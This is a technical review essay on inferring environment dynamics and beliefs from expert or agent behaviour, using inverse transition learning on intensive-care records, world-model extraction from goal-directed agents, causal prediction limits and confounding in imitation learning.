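Benac and colleagues first tested the method in environments whose true dynamics they knew. Their Gridworld has 25 squares and four actions. A move goes as intended 80 per cent of the time and otherwise slips to a square next to the intended one. The reward is 10 at the goal, −5 on certain squares ("soft walls") and −0.1 on every other square. They also generated ten Randomworlds, each with 15 states and five actions, in which each action can lead to any of five randomly chosen states. State 1 has the highest reward and state 15 the lowest.

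They then tested transfer by changing the reward, moving the soft walls in Gridworld and reversing the ranking of the states in the Randomworlds. The table shows their averages for the least exact simulated expert, who had several acceptable actions in about 40 per cent of states, and the intensive-care results for ε = 5. "Acceptable action" is the share of states in which planning with the learned model produced an action in the true ε-ball or, for intensive care, one the clinicians used.

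| | Counts | Soft constraint | Inverse transition learning | Bayesian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld: acceptable action | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Gridworld: the same, new reward | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Gridworld: constraints violated | 23.1 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gridworld: total reward, worst 1% of datasets | −5 | 56 | 104 | 105 |
| Gridworld: running time (seconds) | 0.01 | 117 | 0.32 | 14,384 |
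| Randomworlds: acceptable action | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Randomworlds: the same, new reward | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Randomworlds: constraints violated | 17.2 | 11.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Randomworlds: running time (seconds) | 0.0 | 37 | 0.65 | 5,561 |
| Intensive care: acceptable action | 0.52 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 |
| Intensive care: the same, new reward | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Intensive care: constraints violated | 61 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
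| Intensive care: running time (seconds) | – | 118 | 2.23 | – |

Using the expert's choices clearly beats counting alone on the original task. The evidence for hard constraints over soft ones is more mixed. In Gridworld, the single model fitted with hard constraints chooses no better on average than the soft-constraint model. It does much better in the worst 1 per cent of datasets, but that figure probably comes from only a few datasets, and in the worst 5 per cent the two are almost equal (109.7 and 108.8). In the Randomworlds, hard constraints have a large advantage. The counts of zero violated constraints are not evidence either way, because the method runs until no constraints are violated.

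Benac and colleagues tested their method on simulated experts that were near-optimal by their own definition, and Herman and colleagues tested theirs on a traveller that followed their own formula. Both methods did well, but we can't tell from these experiments how either would do with an expert built to the other's assumption.

The single model is also very fast to fit, but the Bayesian version takes about four hours on a grid of 25 squares, more than a hundred times as long as the soft-constraint method.

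Transfer went well in Gridworld but badly in the Randomworlds, where the single model barely beat counting and the Bayesian version did worse than counting. This may be because the Randomworlds task reverses the ranking of states, so the best action is roughly the one that used to be the worst. The expert's choices separate the good actions from the rest but do not rank the rest, so they give little help in finding the action that used to be worst. In Gridworld the goal stays where it was, and much of what the expert did still makes sense.

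The 2023 experiments by Benac and colleagues also help separate what the constraints enforce from what the method learns. They used a world with 15 states and six actions, and averaged results over 1,000 datasets. In states where the expert used one action, the method chose it 100 per cent of the time because the constraints required it. In states with several acceptable actions, the constraints do not determine which is best. With ε = 3, the method found the best action in these states 53 per cent of the time from 15 episodes, compared with 44 per cent for counting. The figures from 300 episodes were 55 and 53 per cent. So the method learns something beyond what the constraints enforce, but much less than one would infer from the perfect scores.

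### Better decisions from a barely better model

Benac and colleagues also measured each learned model's distance from the true dynamics using total variation, which adds up the differences between the estimated and true probabilities. In Gridworld, the distance was 141.37 for counting and 137.05 for inverse transition learning, each with a standard deviation of about 4, and 137.62 for the soft-constraint model.

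There are 100 combinations of square and action, and the differences for each can add up to at most 2, so the worst possible score appears to be 200. If so, the fitted model puts about 69 per cent of the probability for an average action in the wrong place, compared with 71 per cent for counting. A model that treated all 25 squares as equally likely destinations would score roughly 160. The improvement is larger in the Randomworlds, from 111 to 102 out of a possible 150.

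Yet the share of acceptable actions in Gridworld rose from 0.37 to 0.65. Planning requires only that the model rank the right action first, and many wrong models do. In the ward, a₁ is the best choice whether a₂ works 40 per cent of the time or never. In Gridworld, each action has 24 free probabilities, and an inequality restricts only one weighted average of them, so the fit can correct that average and leave nearly everything else unchanged.

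On average, the Bayesian samples are no closer to the truth (159) than samples from the counts without any constraints (160). This may not matter to someone using the model to plan on a similar task, but good decisions don't show that the model correctly predicts what a treatment does to a patient.

### Acceptable actions missing from the record

The gap rule treats every unused action as a poor one, but in a small dataset an acceptable action can easily be absent by chance.

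Benac and colleagues describe Gridworld datasets of five episodes with 15 steps each, or 75 decisions, an average of three per square. If the expert is equally likely to choose either of two acceptable actions, there is a one in four chance that three visits will record only one of them. The Randomworld datasets average two visits per state, which raises the chance to one in two. Each time this happens, the constraints exclude the true dynamics. Sampling many models does not prevent this, because every sample must satisfy the same mistaken inequality.

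It is unclear whether the experiments test this risk. Elsewhere, Benac and colleagues describe a different procedure, in which they choose some states at random and record every acceptable action ten times in each (five times in the Randomworlds). No acceptable action can be missing from such data. If the reported results come from that procedure, they overstate how well the method would perform on ordinary records.

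### Results in intensive care

The intensive-care data come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. They contain about 100,000 transitions, or nearly 2,800 per state on average, so a common treatment is unlikely to be missing by chance. A treatment that clinicians used in 4 per cent of visits to a typical state has about 110 recorded outcomes, but because of the 5 per cent filter, the method counts it as unacceptable even if those outcomes were good.

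The method scores perfectly on acceptable actions because its constraints force the fitted model to favour, in every visited state, an action that the clinicians used often enough to count as acceptable. The score is therefore not evidence that the method finds good treatments. Choosing the most common treatment in each state would also score 1, but Benac and colleagues do not include that comparison. The method matched the single best action in 51 per cent of states, compared with 33 per cent for counting. Nobody knows the true best treatment, so this figure must also measure agreement with the clinicians, and no score in the experiment shows whether patients would recover more often.

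The scores under a new reward that ignores oxygen are even harder to interpret. The clinicians presumably considered oxygen, so their choices are an unreliable guide to what is best under that reward.

One pattern in the results supports the complaint about the soft-constraint method. Counting scored 0.52 for acceptable actions whether ε was 5, 10 or 15, which suggests that the scoring standard did not change. The soft-constraint method does not use ε, so its score should have stayed constant too, but it was 0.56, 0.68 and 0.43. The most likely explanation is that the fit settles on a different solution from one run to the next.

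For fluid given alone in the state where clinicians never used it, inverse transition learning spreads the probability across next states much more widely than the soft constraint, which put it all on one. In the three most likely next states, blood pressure or creatinine improves or the patient stays the same. Benac and colleagues present this as medically plausible, but they also note that the probabilities are close to uniform, so the ranking is weak evidence. The constraint is also mild, because a patient whose reward averages 35 has a total discounted value of about 700, and a gap of 5 is less than 1 per cent of that.

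Benac and colleagues also propose a warning sign for transfer, which they call Bayesian regret. They take pairs of sampled models, find the best policy for each, and calculate how much reward is lost by using one model's policy in the other. A large average loss means the best policy differs substantially between samples. In the simulated worlds, policies tended to perform worse on tasks with higher regret. In intensive care with ε = 5, regret rose from 2.49 to 2.80 under the new reward, and the share of acceptable actions fell from 1 to 0.90.

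With ε = 10, however, regret fell from 0.55 to 0.44 while the share of acceptable actions still dropped, to 0.94. The same happened with ε = 15. The reward scale is probably part of the reason. Rewards run from 10 to 60 in the original task but only from 30 to 60 when oxygen no longer counts, so mistakes lose less reward in the new task even if the models disagree just as much. Regret would be a more useful warning if it accounted for the size of the rewards.

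### An uncertain reward and coarse states

All these results assume that the analyst knows the reward. In the 2024 version of their work, Benac and colleagues suggest combining the method with inverse reinforcement learning to learn the reward and the dynamics together. The two can be hard to tell apart, because an expert who walks around a square may be avoiding either a penalty or an unreliable path.

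Benac and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles only discrete, fully observable states. A real patient's condition varies continuously, and clinicians see much that the records leave out. The 36 states put every mean blood pressure below 70 in the same category, so patients with pressures of 69 and 40 can count as identical. Finer categories would help, but ten levels for each of the four readings would produce 10,000 states and 400 million transition probabilities. The 100,000 recorded transitions would then average ten per state, and acceptable treatments would again be missing from the data by chance.

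## How much of the world's dynamics behaviour can reveal

Only some of these difficulties come from short records. Even if an analyst watched an optimal clinician in the ward forever, they could only conclude that the success rate of the untried treatment a₂ is between 0 and 0.7.

Some facts about a₂ would not show in the clinician's choices at all. For example, patients who are not stable in the morning might have either a fever or a dangerously fast pulse. If the reward is 0 in both cases, the value of a₂ does not depend on what share of its failures are fevers, so the clinician would make the same choices whatever that share is.

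### What one goal reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, quantify how much an optimal policy reveals about an environment's dynamics. If an analyst initially knows nothing about the dynamics of an environment with n states and m actions, learning which policy is optimal for some known reward provides exactly n × log₂ m bits of information about those dynamics. Each bit halves the volume of possible dynamics.

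The proof treats every possible set of dynamics as a point in a large space. A policy picks one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ policies, and each is optimal in some region of the space. These regions all have the same volume. If one policy is optimal in an environment, swapping the effects of its actions with those of a rival policy in every state where the two differ makes the rival optimal, and this swap preserves volume. Environments with two optimal policies need an exact coincidence between probabilities, so they take up no volume. Learning the optimal policy therefore cuts the space to 1/mⁿ of its volume, which gives n log₂ m bits of information about the dynamics.

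The ward has one decision between two treatments, so the choice of a₁ provides one bit of information. The possible pairs of success rates (p₁, p₂) form a square, and the choice rules out the half where p₂ > p₁.

For the intensive-care model, with 36 states and four treatments, the formula gives 72 bits, enough to rule out all but about one candidate in 5 × 10²¹. But the model has 5,040 free probabilities, so the policy provides only about a seventieth of a bit for each. This helps explain why inverse transition learning chose much better actions in Gridworld even though its model was hardly more accurate.

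The result needs strong assumptions. The agent must see the full state, always take the same action in a given state, and be exactly optimal. The reward must depend only on the state and differ between at least two states. The analyst must start with a uniform distribution over dynamics, or another distribution that doesn't change when the action labels are swapped. An analyst who already partly expects the clinicians' choices learns less from them.

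Real clinicians often use several treatments in the same state, which can reveal more about the dynamics than a single choice. Four treatments can form 15 non-empty sets, so recording which treatments are acceptable could provide up to 3.9 bits per state, compared with 2 bits for a single treatment. Even then, the total across all states is at most 141 bits, while the dynamics contain 5,040 probabilities. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much a near-optimal policy reveals.

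### Reading a probability from a bet

Observing the expert under more goals can reveal much more. Suppose the analyst could offer the ward's clinician a sure reward c as an alternative to giving a₂, which is worth 9p₂. An optimal clinician takes the sure reward once c exceeds 9p₂, so if the switch comes at 3.6, p₂ is 0.4. Each choice gives only an inequality, but the choices on either side of the switch bound p₂ from above and below.

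Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, found a way to do this with an agent that accepts instructions, using the number of successes in a long series of trials in place of a sure reward. Imagine such an agent working in the ward, where p₂ is 0.4 but the analyst does not know it. The procedure goes as follows:

1. The analyst chooses a number of trials, say ten, and a threshold k.
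2. The analyst gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can give a₂ to ten patients in turn and have *at most* k of them stable, or do the same and have *more than* k stable. Each way starts with a different agreed action, which commits the agent to it.
3. The analyst notes the agent's opening action.
4. The analyst raises k by one and asks again, until the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k".

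With k = 3, the chance of more than three successes is 62 per cent, so an optimal agent bets on more than three. With k = 4, the chance of at most four successes is 63 per cent, so the agent switches to betting on at most four. The switch comes at the median number of successes, which is always within one of the average, 10p₂. Richens and colleagues subtract a half from the value of k at the switch and divide by the number of trials, which gives an estimate of 0.35 for p₂. With 100 trials, the agent switches at k = 40 and the estimate is 0.395.

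The analyst needs only the agent's first action, so they can stop the agent before any of the ten patients receives a₂. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers all of the dynamics. The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which in the ward requires a steady supply of new patients.

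### How the error depends on the agent

Real agents are not optimal, so Richens and colleagues allow a *failure rate*, δ. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They also define the *depth* of a goal as the number of steps it sets in sequence. A goal with N trials has depth 2N + 1, because each trial involves giving the treatment and getting the required result, and there is one opening action. If the agent meets the standard for all goals up to depth n, the estimate p̂ of a transition probability p satisfies

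|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An agent with δ = 0.5 may bet on an outcome only half as likely as the alternative. With ten trials and p = 0.4, it could switch at k = 3, 4 or 5, so the estimate could be 0.25, 0.35 or 0.45. The table shows the largest error the theorem allows when p = 0.4.

| Trials | Goal depth | Optimal agent (δ = 0) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
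| 100 | 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

An agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success therefore reveals as much with 1,000 trials as an optimal agent does with 100. This helps weak agents less than it seems to, because the agent must still have at least a tenth of the best possible chance on goals with 2,001 steps.

Rare outcomes are the hardest to detect. Suppose a₂ causes a fatal reaction in one patient in a thousand. An optimal agent will bet that no reactions will occur in any series of up to 692 patients, just as it would if the drug were safe. It will bet on at least one reaction only if the series has 693 or more patients.

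Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, showed that much simpler bets are enough. The agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the probability of success p is 0.4, an optimal agent prefers one failure to one success, so p must be at most 0.5. It also prefers one success (0.4) to two failures in a row (0.36), so p must be at least 0.38. These two choices narrow p to a range 0.12 wide, and with longer runs the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

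Cifuentes also extended the original procedure to agents whose choices involve randomness, provided that their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin at every bet reveals nothing through its choices, yet still has at least half the best possible chance of success.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure that uses runs of successes and failures. Their environment had 20 states and five actions, and each action could lead to at most five next states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training.

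For agents trained for 500 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 with goals of depth 10 and 0.155 with goals of depth 600. For agents trained for 10,000 steps, it was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 from depth 200 onwards. The procedure worked even though the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, because each of them failed completely on some goals.

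The remaining error probably came from the agents' own estimates of the dynamics. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations gives an average error of about 0.03, almost exactly the error in the recovered model. Deeper goals could not reduce this error because the agents had no more knowledge to reveal.

But these agents were an easy test, because the procedure recovered a model of the environment that each agent had explicitly estimated and used for planning. The theorem also covers agents with no explicit model, since it depends only on how well they perform, but the experiment did not include any. The theorem shows only that someone who can question an agent could extract information about the environment from it, not that the agent uses this information for planning.

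### Why short-sighted agents reveal little

The procedure needs goals that extend over several steps. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is optimal only at goals for the very next state, such as having the patient stable by morning, its choices put no limit on any single transition probability. Those choices would also be optimal in a world where all actions have identical effects, and in that world the shared probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

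The ward's clinician is short-sighted in this sense. The clinician's choice of a₁ implied that p₂ is at most 0.7 only because the records also showed how well a₁ works.

One-step goals of this kind only allow one action to be compared with another. A series of trials lets the analyst compare an action with a chosen number, such as 40 successes in 100. A sure reward does the same in a single step, so the short horizon limits what behaviour can reveal only because of the kind of goal involved. A short-sighted clinician who responded to sure rewards would still reveal p₂.

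### Same beliefs, different choices after an intervention

Even a complete set of transition probabilities does not determine what would happen if someone changed how the environment works. Suppose blood pressure and kidney function tend to change together. The transition probabilities give the chance of each combination after each treatment, but Richens and colleagues point out that they do not identify which of two such quantities affects the other. An agent can achieve every goal in the ward without knowing this, but a doctor who adds a drug that acts only on blood pressure needs to know whether blood pressure affects kidney function.

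Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied how far past behaviour can predict an agent's choices after an *intervention*, which sets some quantity from outside. The agent picks the best decision according to its own causal model, an account of what affects what. They call an agent *grounded* if its beliefs about the effects of each decision match the real effects in the environment where the analyst observed it. An agent is *weakly predictable* if at least one decision would be a mistake under every causal model that fits the data, and *strongly predictable* if the data leave only one decision it could take.

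In the medical example, an AI system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart. A blood-pressure marker, Z, is 1 for types 1 and 4 and 0 for the rest. Doctors then start giving everyone a second drug, which sets Z to 1. The table shows which types do well (1) and which do not (0) under two causal models, M and N.

| Patient type | Z before the drug | Before: treatment 0 | Before: treatment 1 | After, model M: treatment 0 | After, model M: treatment 1 | After, model N: treatment 0 | After, model N: treatment 1 |
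|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share who do well | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Before the drug, the two models, M and N, agree about every patient, so no amount of data from that period can separate them. Afterwards, an agent using M gives treatment 1 and an agent using N gives treatment 0.

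Bellot and colleagues calculate the smallest advantage that each treatment could have over the other. Types 1 and 4 already had Z = 1, so the drug changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 works for both, and treatment 0 works only for type 4. Nobody has observed the other three types with Z = 1. In the worst case for treatment 1, only treatment 0 works for those three types, so treatment 1 scores 0.4 and treatment 0 scores 0.8, a gap of −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, only treatment 1 works for them, so treatment 0 scores 0.2 and treatment 1 scores 1, a gap of −0.8. Neither treatment has a guaranteed advantage, so the data cannot exclude either decision.

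This is the same worst-case reasoning that Manski applies to people who did not receive a treatment, and it gives a useful answer when the intervention affects few people. Suppose that 80 per cent of patients already had Z = 1, and that 70 per cent of all patients are in this group and would be helped by treatment 1, while 40 per cent are in it and would be helped by treatment 0. Even if treatment 0 worked for all of the remaining 20 per cent and treatment 1 for none of them, treatment 1 would still work for 70 per cent of all patients and treatment 0 for only 60 per cent. A grounded agent would therefore certainly not choose treatment 0.

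Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the agent's beliefs can differ from the data by up to 0.1 in total variation, the guaranteed gaps in the medical example fall to −0.55 and −0.88. Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour can never exclude any decision if the agent knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what.

The same limit applies to an analyst who wants to learn about the world rather than predict the agent. M and N fit the hospital's records equally well, so both belong to the feasible set, and the analyst cannot tell from the records which treatment suits patients who take the second drug.

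Watching the agent after the intervention would help, because an agent that believes N would not then give treatment 1. Richens and Everitt proved a general theorem along these lines in 2024. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains it with a choice between two treatments, where a hidden factor decides which one works. The analyst sets the share of patients who have the factor, tells the agent the figure, and looks for the share at which the agent switches treatment.

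For example, suppose one treatment cures 90 per cent of patients with the factor and nobody else, while the other cures only patients without it. If an optimal agent switches between them when 40 per cent of patients have the factor, the two treatments must be equally good at that point. The first cures 0.4 × 0.9 = 36 per cent of all patients, so the other must cure 60 per cent of those without the factor.

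The theorem covers agents that stay within δ of the best expected reward under every intervention in a large family, including some that hide information from the agent. In almost all decision problems it considers, such an agent's choices determine a causal model of everything that affects the reward. The error in this model shrinks to zero as δ does, so an optimal agent's choices determine the model exactly. The theorem assumes that the agent knows which intervention is in force and that its decision does not change the other quantities that the reward depends on. The second assumption excludes most treatment over several days, where each decision alters the patient's condition and so the next decision.

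### A clinician's fixed record

A hospital database allows very little of this questioning. The intensive-care model has 5,184 transition probabilities, one for each combination of state, treatment and next state. With 100 trials per bet, an efficient search needs about seven questions per probability, or about 36,000 in total. To answer them, a clinician would have to accept goals such as having at most 40 of the next 100 patients stable, and be good at achieving them. Clinicians' practice at making patients better is no reason to expect them to be good at pursuing other goals.

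The 2024 theorem also assumes that the analyst can question the agent without limit and see its exact policy, whereas a record contains a finite number of choices, some of them inconsistent. Levine lists as an open problem how many sampled choices would be enough to recover a causal model to a given accuracy.

A clinician's answers would reveal beliefs, too. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent acts well only by the standards of its own model, their procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is true. Outcomes in a hospital record can partly check those beliefs, because they show what the treatments clinicians used did.

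Some records contain a little of the variety that these procedures depend on. Suppose that for some patients in the ward a₂ has an extra benefit with a known value of 1, and an optimal clinician still gives them a₁. As before, p₂ is then at most 0.59. For one other patient the extra benefit is worth 3, and the clinician gives a₂. Giving a₂ is optimal only if 3 + 9p₂ is at least 6.3, so p₂ is at least 0.37. If a₂ works equally well in all these patients, its success rate is between 0.37 and 0.59. The outcome for that one patient would reveal much less about p₂ than the clinician's decision to give a₂.

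## When the expert is mistaken or the record leaves something out

Two choices put the success rate of a₂ between 0.37 and 0.59, but only because the clinician who made them was optimal. The step from "the clinician chose a₁" to "a₁ is at least as good as a₂" rests on five assumptions, and the bound can be wrong if any one of them fails:

1. The clinician pursues the reward that the analyst wrote down.
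2. The clinician plans well, so the choice follows from what they want and believe.
3. The clinician's beliefs about the treatments are true.
4. The clinician saw nothing relevant that is missing from the record.
5. The clinician could have given a₂, and would sometimes have done so if it were acceptable.

Benac and colleagues assume that the expert is near-optimal under the true dynamics. This combines two assumptions, that the expert plans well and that the expert's beliefs about the dynamics are true. It helps to separate them because they fail for different reasons.

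### Other goals, poor plans and missing options

Suppose a₂ takes an extra hour of a nurse's time. The clinician subtracts 2 from the reward for this, but the analyst's reward omits it. The clinician then refuses a₂ whenever 9p₂ − 2 is below 6.3, which is true for any p₂ up to 0.92. The analyst still concludes from the refusal that p₂ is at most 0.7.

A single choice rarely shows which assumption has failed. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. The person may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects.

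An expert whose beliefs are all accurate can still plan badly. In the two-stage version of a₂, the patient is not stable until the second morning. If both stages always work, a₂ is worth 8.1, compared with 6.3 for a₁. But a clinician who looks only as far as the next morning sees no benefit in a₂ and gives a₁. The analyst then wrongly concludes that the two stages together succeed at most 78 per cent of the time.

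An agent can also know what an action does and take it anyway. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) analysed 200 runs of a language model moving around a simple grid. In three of the failures it describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into the wall. Anyone inferring the layout from those moves would conclude that the way was clear. Three cases only illustrate the problem, but the wider results also suggest a loose link between preferences and actions. Preferences fitted to some of the model's moves predicted 45 per cent of its other moves after it had reasoned, and 29 per cent before.

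The last assumption has two parts. Every version of the inequality requires that a₂ was available. If a₂ is unavailable at night because the pharmacy is closed, giving a₁ to a hundred night-time patients provides no evidence about a₂. The gap rule also requires that clinicians use every acceptable treatment, and a ward protocol can prevent them from doing so.

### False beliefs

When the clinician's beliefs are wrong, the inequality bounds those beliefs rather than the treatments' real effects. If the clinician expects a₁ to work 70 per cent of the time, choosing it shows that they expect a₂ to work no more often. To turn this into a limit on p₂, the analyst has to assume that the clinician's beliefs match the real effects, a property Bellot and colleagues call grounding.

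Doctors widely believed that beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, helped people who had had a heart attack, and routinely prescribed them. Recent trials did not support this belief for all patients. Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, reviews the trials by the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. When this share was between 40 and 49 per cent, the drugs reduced the combined risk of death, another heart attack or a hospital stay for heart failure. When it was 50 per cent or more, pooled trials found no benefit on any outcome.

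The individual trials had seemed to conflict. *Focused Update on Randomized Trials in Acute Coronary Syndromes* reports that a trial of 8,438 patients in Spain and Italy found no significant difference in outcomes with beta-blockers. It also reports that a trial of 5,574 patients in Denmark and Norway, which used a broader definition of a bad outcome, found fewer bad outcomes with beta-blockers (14.2 against 16.3 per cent). Separating patients by heart function explains much of the disagreement.

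An analyst who applied the gap rule to prescribing records would conclude that going without beta-blockers is clearly worse for both groups, but that would be correct only for patients with mildly weakened hearts. More recent records might not correct the mistake, since Jernberg notes that the 2025 American guidelines kept their recommendation despite acknowledging a large negative trial from 2024.

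Such cases are fairly common. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) examined 3,017 trials, of which 1,644 tested established practices. About 24 per cent of those 1,644 trials, or 396, led to medical reversals, meaning the established practice turned out to be no better than an earlier or lesser treatment. The share for medicine as a whole is probably lower, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt. Still, 45 of the reversals were in critical care, the field that supplied the records for inverse transition learning.

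### Inferring what someone wrongly believes

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treated the mistaken belief as the unknown. They assumed that someone who acts badly may be acting nearly optimally under an internal model of the dynamics that differs from the real one. Their program is given the real dynamics and the reward on a set of training tasks, and searches for the internal dynamics that make the person's actions most probable under maximum causal entropy. It does not use what happened after each action, because the person expected something else.

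When the person presses a button, the program can then work out where they expect to end up and take whichever action really leads there.

Many internal models explain the same behaviour equally well. With only one task, any action fits a model in which the person thinks that action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different goals. In some tests they also assumed that people confuse the available actions, so that someone pressing "left" might expect the effect of "down".

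The first tests involved simulated users whose beliefs the researchers had chosen. One moved around a grid of 49 squares using scrambled buttons, and the estimates improved with more tasks. Scrambling the buttons differently in different places made the problem much harder. Another user steered a moving object as if inertia did not exist, and the program recovered that belief.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires three engines to land a craft between two flags. Players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The internal model that best explained their play had a slower game speed than the real game, which makes the forces weaker. With the program's help, players had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions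 rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The help clearly worked, but it is less clear that the players held the belief the program inferred. A player who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly would also do better in a slower game, so the program could reach the same estimate. Assisted craft moved 30 per cent more slowly, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84, which is also consistent with slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because the full calculation is too demanding.

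Later researchers have studied other sources of error. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes apparently irrational choices to imperfect memory, and assumes that both the person and the program know the dynamics. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) uses observations of a person in a household to estimate what they believe about their surroundings. In *MindHelper* (2026), a robot fetches an apple from the refrigerator for a man who is looking for it in the wrong place. *BASIS* (2026) tests whether AI assistants notice when a request rests on a false belief, as when a user asks them to reinstall software that is already installed elsewhere on the computer.

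The helper in these studies has some independent access to the facts, so it can compare them with what the person seems to believe. An analyst studying a₂ has no such access, because there are no records of what a₂ does. Clinicians avoid a₂ whether it actually works badly or they only believe that it does.

### A hidden difference between patients

An expert with true beliefs can still mislead an analyst who sees less than the expert did. Suppose a drug raises the chance of survival from 0.4 to 0.6 in severe cases and from 0.90 to 0.95 in mild ones. Its side effects are as bad as a 0.1 drop in that chance, so clinicians rightly give it only to severe cases. Half of all patients are severe, but the record omits severity.

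| | Severe cases | Mild cases | What the record shows | True average over all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival with the drug | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.775 |
| Survival without it | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Value with the drug (survival minus 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.675 |
| Value without it | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

Giving the drug to everyone instead of no one would raise survival by 12.5 percentage points, but the drug appears to lower survival by 30 points. Severity is a *confounder*, meaning it influences both who gets the drug and who survives.

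Inverse transition learning would add a second error. Since clinicians seem to use both options in the same state, the closeness constraint requires the options' values to be within ε of each other. With ε = 0.1 and equal numbers of patients, the best fit moves each survival rate by 0.15, to 0.75. The method treats a real difference between two groups of patients as chance, and changes two rates that were accurate for the patients who received each option. In the fitted model, the drug has no effect on survival, so its side effects make it a bad choice for everyone. Withholding the drug would reduce survival in severe cases from 0.6 to 0.4.

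By coincidence, 0.75 is closer than the recorded rates to the true averages over all patients, because the drug's net benefit or harm is small in both groups. But if only 10 per cent of severe patients would survive without the drug, the record would be the same, since clinicians never leave a severe case untreated. The true averages would then be 0.675 with the drug and 0.5 without it, and the closeness constraint would exclude them because they differ by more than 0.1.

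Copying the clinicians does not work either. An imitator who cannot see severity and gives the drug to a random half of patients gets an average value of about 0.66, while the clinicians get 0.7. The best policy that ignores severity is to give the drug to everyone, and it gets only 0.675.

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prove a general result of this kind. If hidden information can affect both the rewards and the next states, and every combination of state, action and reward has some chance of appearing in the record, then in at least one model that fits the record perfectly, no policy based on the recorded states does as well as the expert. Their model draws a new value for the hidden factor at every step. That suits a single decision about the drug, but severity usually persists from one day to the next, so several days of treatment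 would need a different model.

### Bounds that allow for hidden information

The analyst can still bound the dynamics by allowing the outcomes that nobody observed to take any value. If T̃ is the recorded frequency of a next state after action a, and P(a | s) is how often the expert took that action, Ruan and colleagues show that the true probability satisfies

T̃(s′ | s, a) × P(a | s) ≤ T(s′ | s, a) ≤ T̃(s′ | s, a) × P(a | s) + 1 − P(a | s)

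In the example, survival if everyone got the drug lies between 0.3 and 0.8, and survival if nobody did lies between 0.45 and 0.95. Each range contains the true value, but the ranges overlap too much to show whether the drug helps.

An analyst who makes the right comparison can use the clinicians' competence to narrow these ranges. The clinicians were right about each patient they treated, so the drug was worth its cost for the treated patients as a group. Of those patients, 60 per cent survived, and at most 50 per cent would have survived without the drug. Survival if nobody got it is therefore at most 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, down from 0.95. The same argument about untreated patients doesn't narrow the ranges, because it only implies that their survival with the drug would have been at most 1.

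This inequality holds whatever the clinicians saw because it compares two options for the same patients, whereas the misleading inference compared treated patients with different, healthier ones. Manski and Nagin's analysis of the Utah judges also compares options for the same people, so it allows for judges knowing things about offenders that the files leave out.

Another approach is to assume a limit on how strongly the hidden factor can influence the choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes bounds that allow a hidden factor to multiply or divide the odds of receiving a treatment by at most Γ. With Γ = 1 it has no influence, and with Γ = 2 it can at most double or halve the odds. If the factor can influence every decision, the bounds widen exponentially with the number of decisions and become useless after a handful. No such limit would hold in the drug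 example, because severity completely determines who gets the drug.

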